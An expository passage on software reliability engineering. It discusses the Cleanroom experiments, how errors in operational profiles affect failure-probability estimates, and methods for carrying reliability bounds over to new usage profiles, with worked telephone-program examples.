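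The only controlled experiment discussed here took place at the University of Maryland. Selby, Basili and Baker (1986) published the results in *Cleanroom software development*, and a journal version followed in 1987. Fifteen teams of three students each built the same message-processing system, in programs of 800 to 2,300 lines. Ten teams used Cleanroom and five used a more traditional approach. Six of the ten Cleanroom teams delivered at least 91 percent of the required functions. The Cleanroom programs generally met the requirements more completely and passed a higher proportion of tests drawn from expected use. All ten Cleanroom teams made every scheduled delivery, compared with two of the other five. Although 86 percent of the Cleanroom developers to some extent missed being able to run their programs, 81 percent said they would use the approach again.

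The difference in deliveries is unlikely to be due to chance. If the method had no effect, there would be only about a 2 percent chance that all three teams that missed a delivery were in the traditional group. But Cleanroom teams differed from the others in several ways, including formal specification, verification without running the code and independent testing, so we can't tell how much each one helped. The programs were also small enough for three people to understand completely, which is rarely true of an industrial product.

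NASA then tried Cleanroom on production software at its Goddard Space Flight Center. *The cleanroom case study in the Software Engineering Laboratory* reports evidence that failure rates were lower than on the laboratory's typical projects, and suggests that the method may increase productivity. It describes the analysis as preliminary. Because the study compares different projects rather than two teams building the same software, differences in staff or difficulty could explain part of the result.

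### Beizer's objections

Beizer (1997), in *Cleanroom process model*, agreed with much of Cleanroom but strongly opposed its rejection of every form of testing except random tests based on use. He considered the attack on unit testing especially harmful and said it promoted "dangerous malpractice". He also pointed out that Cleanroom had not entered the mainstream after more than 20 years of advocacy, while formal inspections and systematic coverage testing had. *Counterclaims*, a lecture slide from the University of Washington, lists other objections from Beizer: the comparisons with other methods may be unfair, Cleanroom relies too much on reliability models, and good operational models are especially hard to get.

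Mills had died the year before Beizer's article appeared, but he had already addressed some of these points in earlier work. He argued that the mistakes people make in verification are mostly simple blunders, which random tests expose efficiently, whereas debugging leaves behind deeper faults. The shorter correction times on the early IBM project support this, with the reservations already given. Mills also claimed that usage testing is 30 times as effective as coverage testing at increasing the mean time to failure. He and Cobb had earlier calculated a factor of 21 from Adams's data, and the larger figure comes from the same data and has the same weakness.

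On unit testing, Beizer seems to have the stronger case. A zero-failure bound depends on the tests the final version has passed, so it is equally valid whether or not the programmers ran their own code beforehand. A team could therefore keep unit testing and still certify the finished program with random sessions from a usage model. Mills may have been right that some programmers rely on debugging when they should think harder about the design, but that is a reason to add verification rather than ban unit tests.

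Cleanroom's advocates have a weaker answer to the objection about operational models. Mills acknowledged that defining realistic usage statistics is "a substantial job", and that they may not match any individual user exactly. *Cleanroom experience*, a University of St Andrews page accompanying a software engineering textbook, notes that most reports of success came from the method's own developers, and that nobody knows whether Cleanroom would work in organisations with less skilled and less committed engineers. It adds that interest was considerable in the late 1990s, but that no recent reports of use are known.

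## What errors in the profile do to the estimate

Even a carefully built profile will be wrong to some extent. Kamavaram and Goševa-Popstojanova (2003), in *Sensitivity of Software Usage to Changes in the Operational Profile*, give the example of a spacecraft's flight control system, where physical events activate critical parts of the software and nobody knows in advance how often they will occur. Differences between customers and later changes in use, described earlier, add to the error.

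### Errors when the program is fixed

Suppose that a program is finished and its makers know the failure probability θ_k of each operation. Let Δp_k be operation k's actual share of use minus the share they estimated. The failure probability that customers see then differs from the estimate by

error = Σ θ_k Δp_k

The differences Δp_k add up to zero, because both sets of shares add up to 1. Half the sum of their absolute values is called the total variation distance between the two profiles, written D here. It is the proportion of use that the team assigned to the wrong operations. The error is largest when all of that use belongs to the least reliable operation and the team assigned it to the most reliable one, so

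|error| ≤ D × (highest θ_k − lowest θ_k)

For customer A of the telephone program, the estimated failure probability was 0.00028. If 1 percent of A's demands were forwarded calls that the team mistook for ordinary calls, correcting the mistake raises the estimate by 0.01 × (0.001 − 0.0001) = 0.000009, or about 3 percent. If they were conference calls instead, the estimate rises by 0.01 × (0.01 − 0.0001) = 0.000099, or about 35 percent. D is 0.01 in both cases, but the second increase is 11 times as large because conference calls fail much more often than forwarded calls.

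The bound can be much larger than the error. Between customers A and B, D is 0.40 and the bound is about 0.0040, while their failure probabilities differ by 0.0021. *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty* (Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo, 2020) gives an example in which the error equals the bound. A service has five classes of input, and the least and the most reliable of them swap shares of 0.10 and 0.40, which raises the estimated failure probability from 0.0026 to 0.0052.

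If every operation's estimated share of use is within a factor of two of its actual share, the estimated failure probability is also within a factor of two of the actual one, because each term p_kθ_k is. This bound does not apply if the team forgot an operation, because that operation's estimated share is zero.

### Why many small errors do little harm

The most reassuring published result comes from Musa (1994), *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors*. According to Pietrantuono and colleagues, the error in the estimate was less than a fifth of the error in the occurrence probability in 99.4 percent of the configurations Musa studied. They do not explain how Musa chose the configurations or whether the errors were percentages of the original values.

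If they were percentages, and Musa changed one operation's share at a time, dilution would explain the result. When an operation accounts for 5 percent of a program's failures, a 20 percent error in its share changes the total failure probability by only about 1 percent. The telephone program has much less dilution because its three operations each account for about a third of customer A's failures. If conference calls are 2 percent of use instead of 1 percent, the error in that share is 100 percent and the failure probability changes by 35 percent. A typical profile with dozens of operations should have more dilution, unless one or two operations cause most of the failures.

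Errors in several shares can also partly cancel. A team that counts demands in a usage log will overestimate some shares and underestimate others by chance. If it counts n independent demands, the resulting standard error in θ(p) is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the θ_k, weighted by their shares. For customer A, s is about 0.0010. A log of 1,000 demands, or ten days of A's use, gives a standard error of about 11 percent of the failure probability. With 10,000 demands, it falls to under 4 percent.

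Longer logs don't help if they describe the wrong customers, or if the team has systematically left out inputs that the software handles unreliably, such as users' mistakes, because those errors all push the estimate in the same direction.

Rare operations need particular care, because even a small absolute error can be a large fraction of a rare operation's share of use. Kamavaram and Goševa-Popstojanova concluded from three applications that rarely executed components are the most sensitive to changes in the profile. They point out that these components often handle exceptions and recovery. In the online shop they studied, the components for adding an item to the cart and paying were by far the most sensitive to a switch from occasional buyers to heavy ones.

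However, their measure of sensitivity is an upper limit on the change. One of the other applications, written for the European Space Agency, prepares data files that describe arrays of antennas. For one change of profile, the limit was 81 percent for the least-used of its three components and 59 percent for the next least-used. The transition probabilities imply that the first component's share of execution fell by about 8 percent and the second's by about 19 percent. Rarely used components are a sensible place to look first, but their shares won't always change most.

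### When the tests followed the wrong profile

The profile sets the weights in the sum, but testers also use it to decide how often to test each operation. If they underestimate an operation's share, they test it too little and leave more of its faults in the program. Customers use that operation more than the team expected, and it is also less reliable than it would have been with the right profile.

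The size of this second effect depends on how long testing lasts. Suppose one fault causes all the conference-call failures in the telephone program, making one conference call in 100 fail. Conference calls make up 2 percent of actual use. The testers run 10,000 demands drawn from their estimated profile, and programmers remove the fault if it causes a failure. The table gives the expected number of conference-call failures per million demands after testing.

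| Estimated share of conference calls | Chance that the fault survives testing | Failures under the estimated profile | Failures in actual use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (correct) | 14% | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| 1% | 37% | 37 | 74 | 37 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 30 | 121 | 91 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 200 | 200 |

If the team estimates the share at 1 percent, customers see twice as many failures as the team expects and 2.7 times as many as they would have seen if the team had used the right profile. Even a perfect measurement under the estimated profile would not reveal the difference. If the team estimates the share at zero, it expects no conference failures, but this is the estimate that leaves customers with the most of them.

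The difference also grows faster than the mistake in the share. Underestimating the share by two percentage points instead of one makes the difference more than five times as large. If nobody repairs the program, doubling every Δp_k only doubles the error.

Chen, Mathur and Rego also found nonlinear growth in the simulation they describe in *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, presented at the same 1994 conference as Musa's paper. They used a software tool to generate random flow graphs, which are diagrams of the possible routes through a program, and to introduce errors into the operational profile. They then calculated reliability with the Musa-Okumoto and Goel-Okumoto growth models, and with a version of each that also accounts for how much of the code the tests have covered. The Goel-Okumoto model's curve has the same shape as that of Musa's basic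 model.

The error in the reliability estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile, according to Chen, Mathur and Rego's own summary, although Pietrantuono and colleagues describe the growth as linear. In a companion study, *Investigating Coverage-Reliability Relationship and Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, Chen, Garg and colleagues found the same nonlinear growth for the two models without coverage. This adds little independent support, because three of the four authors also wrote the first study and the two studies presumably used similar simulated programs. Both groups called for more robust models.

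### A controller with six known faults

The effect can be much larger for faults in real software than in the conference example. In *Estimating PLC logic program reliability*, Bishop studied the control and protection logic for a motor-driven industrial device. The logic ran on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a kind of industrial computer, and had 36 on-off inputs and 10 outputs. Bishop took the six faults that the customer's tests had found and put them back one at a time in a simulator, to measure how often each caused a failure under two ways of choosing inputs at random.

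The two profiles gave very different results. In the first, which Bishop called uniform random testing, each input had an even chance of being on or off. The second, a balanced profile, used input probabilities that made a change in one input likely to change an output.

| Fault | Failures per test, uniform random | Failures per test, balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00020 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.00014 | 0.40 |
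| 3 | 0.00015 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.00004 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.00021 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.00002 | 0.30 |

Bishop then calculated the expected failure probability after T tests when testers use one profile and customers another. As in the earlier comparison of debug and operational testing, each fault contributes q(1 − d)ᵀ, where q is its failure probability in use and d its failure probability in testing.

According to this formula, about two of the program's six faults should remain after 10,000 uniform random tests, and Bishop's simulation of those tests did find four. The expected failure probability would then be about 0.00016 under the test profile. Under the balanced profile it would be roughly 0.7, if we add the faults' contributions and ignore demands on which two faults cause a failure together. A controller could therefore pass thousands of tests without a failure and still fail on most demands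 under the balanced profile.

When Bishop reversed the profiles, the failure probability in use was about two orders of magnitude lower than in testing. The balanced tests exposed every fault often, and the surviving faults rarely caused failures in uniform random use. So for the same program, with the same faults and the same distance between the profiles, a profile error can be severe or harmless depending on which profile is used for testing. The next section covers the scale factors Bishop calculated for adjusting a reliability bound to a new profile.

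Neither profile represents how operators would run the device, and a real team is unlikely to confuse two patterns of use this different, so the figures are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens.

### A program on which the profile hardly mattered

In *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996) found that errors in the profile did not heavily affect the accuracy of reliability predictions, though the size of the effect depended on how accurately the system had been tested. Their case study used a software system whose faults were known in advance, so they could measure its actual reliability during testing and compare it with the predictions of several growth models. They repeated the comparison for various operational profiles.

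The conference fault suggests why testing matters so much. Suppose again that its actual share of use is 2 percent and the estimated share is 1 percent. After 100 tests, customers see about 99 more failures per million demands than the team expects. The difference falls to 37 after 10,000 tests and to less than 0.01 after 100,000. The estimate is still wrong by a factor of two at that point, but the fault is almost certainly gone, so nobody would notice the error.

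Even Bishop's controller would eventually become reliable under both profiles. By the formula above, a million uniform random tests would reduce its expected failure probability under the balanced profile below one in a billion.

Growth models can make large errors even when the profile is right, which may be another reason Pasquini and colleagues saw little effect. If a model's prediction is already wrong by 50 percent, a profile error that changes it by 10 percent will be hard to see.

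### Later experiments

Pietrantuono and colleagues call the early studies quite contradictory, and the later studies they cite do not resolve the question. Cai and colleagues found in 2008 that inaccurate profiles affected the accuracy of reliability estimates from several testing techniques, but Silva and colleagues found in 2010 that changes of profile did not affect the predictions of two growth models based on code coverage.

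Pietrantuono and colleagues also ran experiments on five web services that process text, for example by detecting its language. They divided the inputs to each service into four to six classes, both valid and invalid, and ran 500 tests split equally among the classes. They counted a failure whenever a service accepted an invalid request or rejected a valid one, which may partly explain the high failure rates. They then changed each class's share at random and measured the "true" failure probability with 10,000 requests under the new profile. A separate experiment included a larger change.

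| Service | Estimate from testing | True value, smaller change | Estimate from testing, second experiment | True value, larger change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Renku | 0.289 | 0.249 | 0.180 | 0.029 |
| Sonnet | 0.094 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.068 |
| Idyl E3 | 0.188 | 0.182 | 0.194 | 0.090 |
| Verso | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.150 | 0.240 |

After the smaller change, the estimates for four services were 3 to 16 percent too high, but the estimate for Prose was more than twice the true value. After the larger change, the estimate for Renku was about six times too high and the estimate for Verso was 37 percent too low. A researcher who had studied only one service under the smaller change could therefore have concluded either that profile errors hardly matter (from Idyl E3) or that they matter a great deal (from Prose).

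Even the smaller change could be large. Pietrantuono and colleagues describe it as about 30 percent, but they produced it by adding a random number between −0.3 and 0.3 to each share and rescaling. A service with four classes starts with shares of 0.25, so a class could disappear altogether. It is striking, then, that four of the estimates stayed so close. Some of the differences in the table, however, may have nothing to do with the profile. The test estimate for Renku was 0.289 in one experiment and 0.180 in the other, a large difference to attribute to chance, although both experiments used 500 tests and equal shares.

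### When a profile error matters

The studies seem compatible given what each one measured. Musa's result fits a program whose failures are spread over many operations. Pasquini and colleagues found that the effect depended on testing, as we would expect if testing removes the faults that make operations differ in failure rate. Chen, Mathur and Rego found that the error in the estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile, as it can when testers use the wrong profile to choose their tests. Pietrantuono and colleagues likewise attributed the disagreement to differences in the models and case studies.

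A profile error is harmless if all the operations are about equally reliable, because shifting use between them barely changes the failure rate. It is also harmless in practice if every operation is reliable enough. If no θ_k is above one in a million, no mixture of those operations can fail more often than that. An error that overestimates the share of an unreliable operation makes the estimate too pessimistic, which may waste money but won't lead to more failures than customers were told to expect.

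An error in the profile is severe when the team underestimates the use of an operation that fails much more often than the rest, particularly if testers followed the same wrong profile and stopped before finding most of that operation's faults. Running many tests does not help if few of them use that operation.

The team usually doesn't know the θ_k, so it has to work out how large they could be. The earlier run of 4,603 failure-free demands for customer A included about 46 conference calls, which is compatible with a conference failure probability as high as about 0.095. If one percentage point of A's use turned out to be conference calls instead of ordinary ones, the failure probability could rise by up to 0.00095, nearly doubling the bound of 0.001 that the tests supported. With 460 failure-free conference calls, the possible rise would be only about 0.0001. Extra tests of a rare operation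 can therefore make the estimate much less sensitive to its share of use, and may be cheaper than measuring that share exactly.

### Errors inside an operation

All these formulas assume that each θ_k stays the same when the shares change. Pietrantuono and colleagues make this assumption explicitly. But *Software Operational Profile vs. Test Profile* (Cavamura Jr et al., 2020) reports experimental evidence that people use software in significantly different ways even when they perform the same operations. It also reports signs that tests may not match actual use, and that faults can be concentrated in the untested parts of a program.

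If θ_k changes by Δθ_k, the error has a second part, Σ p_k Δθ_k, where p_k is the actual share. Suppose the team is right that conference calls make up 1 percent of customer A's use, but A's conferences are larger than those in the tests and fail twice as often. A's failure probability rises by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or about 36 percent. Mistaking one percentage point of conference calls for ordinary calls would cause an equally large error, but the team could find that mistake by comparing the estimated and actual shares. Here the shares match, so the comparison would not reveal the error.

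## Carrying a measured figure over to a different profile

A team that finds an error in its profile, or wins a customer with different habits, would like to keep using its existing test results. According to Pietrantuono and colleagues, Keith Miller and colleagues proposed three ways to do this: discard tests that don't fit the new profile, run more tests, or recalculate the estimate using each operation's share of the new use. The usual methods assume that each operation's failure probability θ_k stays the same and only the shares change, from p_k in the tests to p′_k in the new use.

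### Reweighting the results

The simplest method is to estimate each θ_k from that operation's own tests and weight the estimates by the new shares, which gives Σ p′_k f_k/n_k, as in Brown and Lipow's method. Alternatively, testers can weight each failure by p′_k/p_k, add up the weights and divide by the total number of tests. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The two calculations agree when each operation's share of the tests is exactly p_k.

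Suppose testers have run 10,000 demands from customer A's profile and want to estimate the failure rate for customer B, who runs the same telephone program but holds far more conference calls.

| Operation | A's share | B's share | Weight | Failures expected in A's tests | Expected contribution to B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary call | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.9 | 0.00005 |
| Forwarded call | 0.09 | 0.30 | 3.33 | 0.9 | 0.00030 |
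| Conference call | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.00200 |

The contributions add up to 0.00235, which is B's true failure probability, so the method is right on average. But a single run can be far off, because each conference failure adds 0.002 to the estimate. There is a 37 percent chance that the tests include no conference failure, and the estimate then averages 0.00035.

The variance of the weighted estimate is

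[Σ p′_k (p′_k/p_k) θ_k − θ(p′)²] / n

If the tests had followed B's profile, every ratio in this formula would be 1. With A's tests, the conference term is 20 times as large. The standard error is 0.0020, nearly as large as the estimate. With 10,000 demands from B's profile, it would be 0.0005. A's 10,000 demands therefore give an estimate of B's failure probability about as precise as 570 demands from B's profile would.

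Weights can also make an estimate more precise if testers choose the test profile with them in mind. For B, the best division of 10,000 tests is about 15 percent ordinary calls, 28 percent forwarded calls and 58 percent conference calls. The standard error then falls to 0.00034, lower than with B's own profile. However, testers need a fair idea of the θ_k to find this division, and a bad guess can make the estimate worse than ordinary operational testing would. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) mentions a similar technique for machine-learning programs, in which testers choose tests using signs that a program may misclassify an input and still get an unbiased estimate of accuracy in use.

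Reweighting can't help with an operation that the testers never ran. If A's tests had included no conference calls, f_k/n_k for conference calls would be 0/0, so the testers would at least see the gap. The version that weights individual failures would leave out the conference failures and return an average of 0.00035, with no sign that anything was missing.

Testers can apply weights to categories narrower than operations. Suppose a tenth of A's conferences are large, compared with half of B's. A failure in a large conference then gets a weight of (0.20 × 0.5)/(0.01 × 0.1) = 100. This corrects for the difference in conference size, but an estimate with weights of 100 is even less stable than one with weights of 20.

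### A bound from failure-free tests

If all 10,000 of A's demands succeed, reweighting gives an estimate of zero for every customer. A bound is more useful. By the zero-failure calculation described earlier, 10,000 successes give A a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.0003. (The telephone program's true figure for A is 0.00028, which gives it only a 6 percent chance of such a run.)

To carry this bound over to B, rewrite B's failure probability in terms of A's shares. If R is the largest of the ratios p′_k/p_k, then

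θ(p′) = Σ (p′_k/p_k) p_k θ_k ≤ R Σ p_k θ_k = R θ(p)

Conference calls make R 20 here, so the 95 percent bound for B is 20 × 0.0003 = 0.006. B's true failure probability is only 8.4 times A's, because conference calls cause about a third of A's failures. The factor would be exactly 20 if they caused all of them, and testers have to allow for that because a run without failures doesn't show which operations contain the remaining faults.

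The factor is much smaller in the other direction. If 10,000 demands from B's profile succeed, the largest ratio of A's usage to B's is 0.90/0.50 = 1.8, and the bound rises only from 0.0003 to 0.00054. B uses all three operations fairly often, so tests on its profile exercise each of them many times.

### Bishop and Povyakalo's version

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, base their bound on the number of tests in each class of demand. Their main application is a nuclear protection system, which shuts the reactor down when a measurement such as temperature or pressure leaves its safe range. The system at Sizewell B, a British power station, went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure probability of 10⁻³. Each kind of incident is a class of demand, and engineers can be very unsure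 how often the rare ones will occur.

Suppose n_k tests of each class have all succeeded. The chance of this result is the product of (1 − θ_k) raised to the power n_k over all the classes. For 95 percent confidence, Bishop and Povyakalo consider every combination of θ_k that makes this chance at least α = 0.05, then look for the combination that gives the new customer the highest failure probability. The exact problem has no simple general solution, because with m classes there are 2ᵐ − 1 candidate answers to check. They therefore replace (1 − θ_k) to the power n_k with e^(−n_kθ_k), which is never smaller. This can only add combinations, so the resulting bound errs on the safe side. The condition becomes

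Σ n_k θ_k ≤ ln(1/α)

For 95 percent confidence the right-hand side is about 3.0, which works like a budget. Raising θ_k by a small amount uses up n_k times that amount and adds p′_k times it to the customer's failure probability. The worst case spends the whole budget on the class with the most use per test, so

bound = (largest p′_k/n_k) × ln(1/α)

For customer B, conference calls make up 0.20 of use and received 100 tests, which again gives 0.006. When the worst class has fewer than three tests, the formula is still safe but too pessimistic, because it uses a failure probability above 1 for that class. At 99 percent confidence, this happens with fewer than five tests.

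Dividing the 10,000 tests by the factor of 20 leaves 500 that are relevant to B: all 100 conference calls, 150 of the 900 forwarded calls and 250 of the 9,000 ordinary calls. These match B's profile exactly, and 500 successes support a bound of 0.006 in the usual way. Miller's group had suggested discarding tests in this way but gave no formal justification, and Bishop and Povyakalo's derivation provides one.

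Their numerical example has 3,000 successful tests in five classes, with only six tests in the rarest. When use matches the tests, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability is 0.0010. If ten percentage points of use move from the most common class to the rarest, the rarest class's share rises from 0.002 to 0.102, a factor of 51. Multiplying the bound by that factor gives 0.051. The exact calculation gives 0.040, so this approximation overstates the bound by about 27 percent.

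A modest number of extra tests removes most of this sensitivity. With 300 more successful tests of the rarest class, a ten-point rise in any one class's share raises the bound to at most about 0.0023. With 300 more for every class, the original bound of 0.0010 holds as long as no share rises by more than ten points. That takes 1,500 extra tests, half as many as the team had already run.

The same approach works for the telephone program. To lower B's bound to 0.0003, testers need 10,000 successful tests in B's proportions, which means 5,000 ordinary, 3,000 forwarded and 2,000 conference calls. They already have enough ordinary calls and need only 2,100 more forwarded calls and 1,900 more conference calls. The resulting 14,000 tests support a bound of 0.0003 for A, B and every mixture of the two. Testing with B's profile from the start would take only 10,000 tests but would support a weaker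 bound for A.

Not every formula of this kind is safe. Bishop and Povyakalo criticise one that W. Ehrenberger proposed in 2013, ln(1/α) × Σ p′_k²/n_k. It averages the values of p′_k/n_k, weighted by use, instead of taking the largest. A rare class with few tests can then have little effect on the result even if it contains all the faults. In the five-class example Ehrenberger's formula gives about 0.006, far below the exact 0.040. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.0021, apparently because they left out the factor ln(1/α).)

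### Rescaling by how often the code runs

The methods so far compare shares of operations or classes of demand. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002), Bishop instead compared how often each part of the program's code runs under the two profiles.

Bishop starts from a bound that holds while the profile stays the same, which comes from Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. As in the earlier comparison of debug and operational testing, a fault that causes a failure with probability q per demand makes an expected contribution, after T tests with repair, of

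q(1 − q)ᵀ

If a fault causes a failure with probability q on each run, and is removed the first time it does, its expected contribution to the failure probability after T tests is q(1 − q)^T. This is small if q is large, because testing has probably removed the fault, and also if q is small, because the fault seldom causes a failure. It is greatest at q = 1/(T + 1), where it is below 1/(eT). A program that started with N faults therefore has an expected failure probability below N/(eT), whatever the individual values of q. For 12 faults and 10,000 tests, this bound is about 0.00044.

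The bound N/(eT) applies to an average over possible test runs, so it has no confidence level. It also requires an estimate of N, the number of faults. For a commercial telephone switch, Bishop estimated N as one and a half times the number of faults already found. The switch's reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use, which Bishop thought might mark the move from field trials to full operation. The bound does not allow for such a change of profile.

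To extend the bound to a new profile, Bishop divides the program into segments, stretches of code with no branches inside them. Let r_j be the average number of times segment j runs in a test, r′_j the same figure in the new use, and L_j its length in lines. Bishop assumes that each fault lies in one segment, that the fault's failure probability is proportional to how often the segment runs, and that every line is equally likely to contain a fault. If a segment runs r′_j/r_j times as often as before, the bound for a fault in it rises by the same factor. The chance that a given fault is in segment j is L_j/L, where L is the length of the whole program, so the average factor is

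S = Σ (L_j/L)(r′_j/r_j)

and the new bound is S × N/(eT).

In a small example, the program has a main segment that always runs and two alternative branches, each 10 lines long. If the tests use one branch 99 percent of the time and customers use the two equally, S is (1 + 0.51 + 50)/3 = 17.2. If the tests use the branches equally and customers use one of them 99 percent of the time, S is (1 + 1.98 + 0.02)/3 = 1.

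S is an average of the ratios, while the earlier bound for B uses the largest one. S is therefore usually smaller, but it offers less protection if the faults are in the segment whose use increases most. Bishop points out that this becomes less likely as the number of faults grows. More seriously, as Bishop also acknowledges, the data can change while the execution rates stay the same. If large conferences run each segment as often as small ones do, S will be 1 for a customer who switches from small to large, even if large conferences fail more often.

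### The reactor-trip program

Bishop tried the method on a program that calculates a reactor's power from several measurements and decides whether to shut the reactor down. The program ran 10,000 times with each of three input profiles. All values were equally likely in the uniform profile, while most fell in the middle of the range in the normal profile and near its ends in the "inverse normal" profile. The table gives the factor S for each change of profile and the highest factor Bishop calculated for a change to any possible profile.

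| Inputs in tests | Uniform in use | Inverse normal in use | Normal in use | Highest for any use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.90 | 6.6 |
| Inverse normal | 3.20 | 1.00 | 6.17 | 10.0 |
| Normal | 114.86 | 345.97 | 1.00 | 1,059.3 |

Much of the program's code handles values near the limits, which normal inputs seldom reach. The normal tests never ran 6 of the 140 executable segments. If the program is then used under the inverse normal profile, these segments run far more often, and the bound rises by a factor of 346. After uniform tests, switching to either of the other two profiles raised the bound by at most 21 percent.

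A segment that never ran has r_j = 0, which would make S infinite. Bishop avoids this by treating the segment as if it had run 1/(eT) times per test, on the grounds that a fault in untested code could cause a failure every time the code runs. Bishop gives this rate as 0.00037 for 10,000 tests, but the formula gives 0.000037. If Bishop used the larger figure in the calculation, the factors for normal tests are too low.

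To find the highest factor for any profile, Bishop replaced each r′_j with the greatest number of times the segment could run. This is pessimistic, because no single profile could run every segment at its maximum rate. With test inputs weighted only slightly towards the ends of the range, the highest factor was 5.0, lower than with uniform inputs.

Bishop then checked the bounds against 12 known faults, using the same calculation as for the industrial controller described earlier. Moving from normal tests to uniform use greatly increased the failure probability, but it stayed below the rescaled bound. The failure probability fell when the move was from uniform tests to normal use. The results for PREPRO, the European Space Agency's antenna program, which had 28 known faults, were also consistent with the bounds, although the predicted factors there were only 1.1 and 3.8. These results are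 encouraging, but they come from two programs, and the calculations assumed perfect repair.

### Fair test profiles

In Bishop's three-segment program, testing the two branches equally made S equal to 1 for any later use. Bishop calls a test profile with this property "fair". For alternative branches, a fair profile runs each one in proportion to its length. If r_j = cL_j for every branch, then L_j r′_j/r_j = r′_j/c. Each run takes exactly one of the alternatives, so their r′_j always have the same total, and S does not depend on how users divide their runs among them. When a branch leads to further branches, its length includes all the code that users can reach only through it.

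Real programs seldom allow a completely fair profile. If customers make a loop repeat more often, all the code inside it runs more and nothing else runs less to compensate. A subroutine shared by several parts of a program causes similar problems. Decisions can also depend on each other. A fair profile might require a value to exceed 10 in half of the tests and to exceed 20 in 90 percent of them, which is impossible.

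Uniform inputs are not always fair either. They worked well for the reactor-trip program, but on the industrial controller described earlier, uniform random tests hardly ever triggered faults that caused failures in 30 to 40 percent of balanced tests.

For these reasons, and because the theory's assumptions were untested on realistic programs, Bishop did not recommend replacing realistic tests with fair ones. A fair profile limits how much the failure rate can change, but realistic tests are better at finding the faults that the customer will meet most often in present use. Bishop suggested keeping the realistic tests and adding others for the code they run least. The added tests can include tests of individual modules. If module tests run segment j another x_j times, r_j in the formula becomes r_j + x_j/T, which makes the most difference where r_j is small.

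### When the new profile is uncertain

Often nobody can say exactly what the new profile will be, but the team can set limits. Suppose that a new customer's forwarded calls will not exceed 20 percent of use and conference calls will not exceed 5 percent. Because the failure probability is a weighted sum, the worst case gives as much use as possible to the least reliable operation, then as much as possible to the next. For the telephone program, this is

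0.05 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.001 + 0.75 × 0.0001 = 0.0008

If we know nothing about how a customer will use the system, the bound on the failure probability is the θ_k of the least reliable operation. Here that is 0.01, because the worst customer makes only conference calls.

Testers who don't know the θ_k can put each operation's maximum possible share into Bishop and Povyakalo's formula. If every maximum is 1, the bound depends only on the operation with the fewest tests. For A, that operation is conference calls, with 100 tests, so the bound for an unknown customer is about 0.03. A bound of 0.001 for every possible customer would need about 3,000 successful tests of each operation, for a total of 9,000 for the telephone program and 600,000 for a product with 200 operations.

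Even this bound holds only for customers whose inputs within each operation resemble those in the tests. Without that restriction, a customer could send the same failing input every time, so the bound would be 1 for any program with a fault.

Worst-case bounds can therefore require a lot of testing. Pietrantuono and colleagues instead describe the uncertain shares with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that sum to 1. It has one parameter for each class of input, which works like a count of past requests. After N_k new requests in class k, the team adds N_k to the parameter for that class. The expected share of a class is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. Each θ_k has its own distribution, which the team updates from the successes and failures in that class.

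In one example, a service with five classes has handled 4,000 requests with five failures, and its expected failure probability is 0.00249. Another 100 requests without a failure lower this to 0.00243. If four of the 100 fail, it rises to 0.00340, which seems a small increase when 4 percent of the new requests failed. The method assumes that each θ_k is fixed, so the 4,000 old requests outweigh the 100 new ones even if the service has recently become worse.

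When the shares and the θ_k are independent, the expected failure probability depends on the shares only through their expected values. Uncertainty about the shares therefore does not change the expected failure probability, but it widens the range of likely values around it. A team that wants to know the risk of exceeding a limit needs the whole distribution of the failure probability.

A team with no records can set every parameter to 1, which Pietrantuono and colleagues describe as starting from ignorance. This gives each class the same expected share, so the estimated failure probability for the telephone program is the 0.0037 already given for equal shares. If the team had listed large and small conferences as separate classes, each with a failure probability of 0.01, the estimate would be 0.0053. Because the estimate depends this much on how the team divided the list, it is a poor basis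 for a decision until real counts have replaced most of the starting values.

When use changes, counts from the old pattern distort the estimate of the new one. Haensel and colleagues count driving conditions across a fleet of autonomous vehicles and add the new counts to the old ones. When the vehicles move to a new city, the makers recalculate the risk and run extra tests. They either run enough to keep the risk below a limit or run a fixed number where testing will reduce the risk most. But suppose a condition made up 1 percent of a million recorded situations in the first city and makes up 10 percent of 50,000 in the second. Its combined share is only 1.4 percent, so the estimate will remain much too low for the new city for a long time.

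Pietrantuono and colleagues deal with this by keeping several versions of the profile, each with a different length of history, and using whichever best predicts the latest batch of requests. In one simulation, the profile changed after 20 batches of 40 requests. From then until about batch 150, the version that used only the latest batch predicted better than the one that used the full history, which by the end of that period predicted almost as well. The drawback of a short history is that shares estimated from 40 requests are very imprecise.

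A developer can also allow for uncertainty in the profile before writing the program. *Software reliability allocation under an uncertain operational profile* (1997) addresses how a project manager should divide a reliability target among modules when the profile may be wrong or may change later. If conference calls might grow from 1 to 20 percent of use, it may be cheaper to make the conference module more reliable from the start than to debate the forecast.

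### Growth models without operational testing

The growth models described earlier use the times between failures, so they need tests that follow the profile. Some later models instead use the failure rate of each fault, so testers can look for faults in any way they like, including debug testing. Once programmers have repaired a fault, the team estimates how often it would have caused failures in actual use, for example by putting it back into the program and running demands from the operational profile. The model then ranks the estimated rates by size and extrapolates to the faults not yet found.

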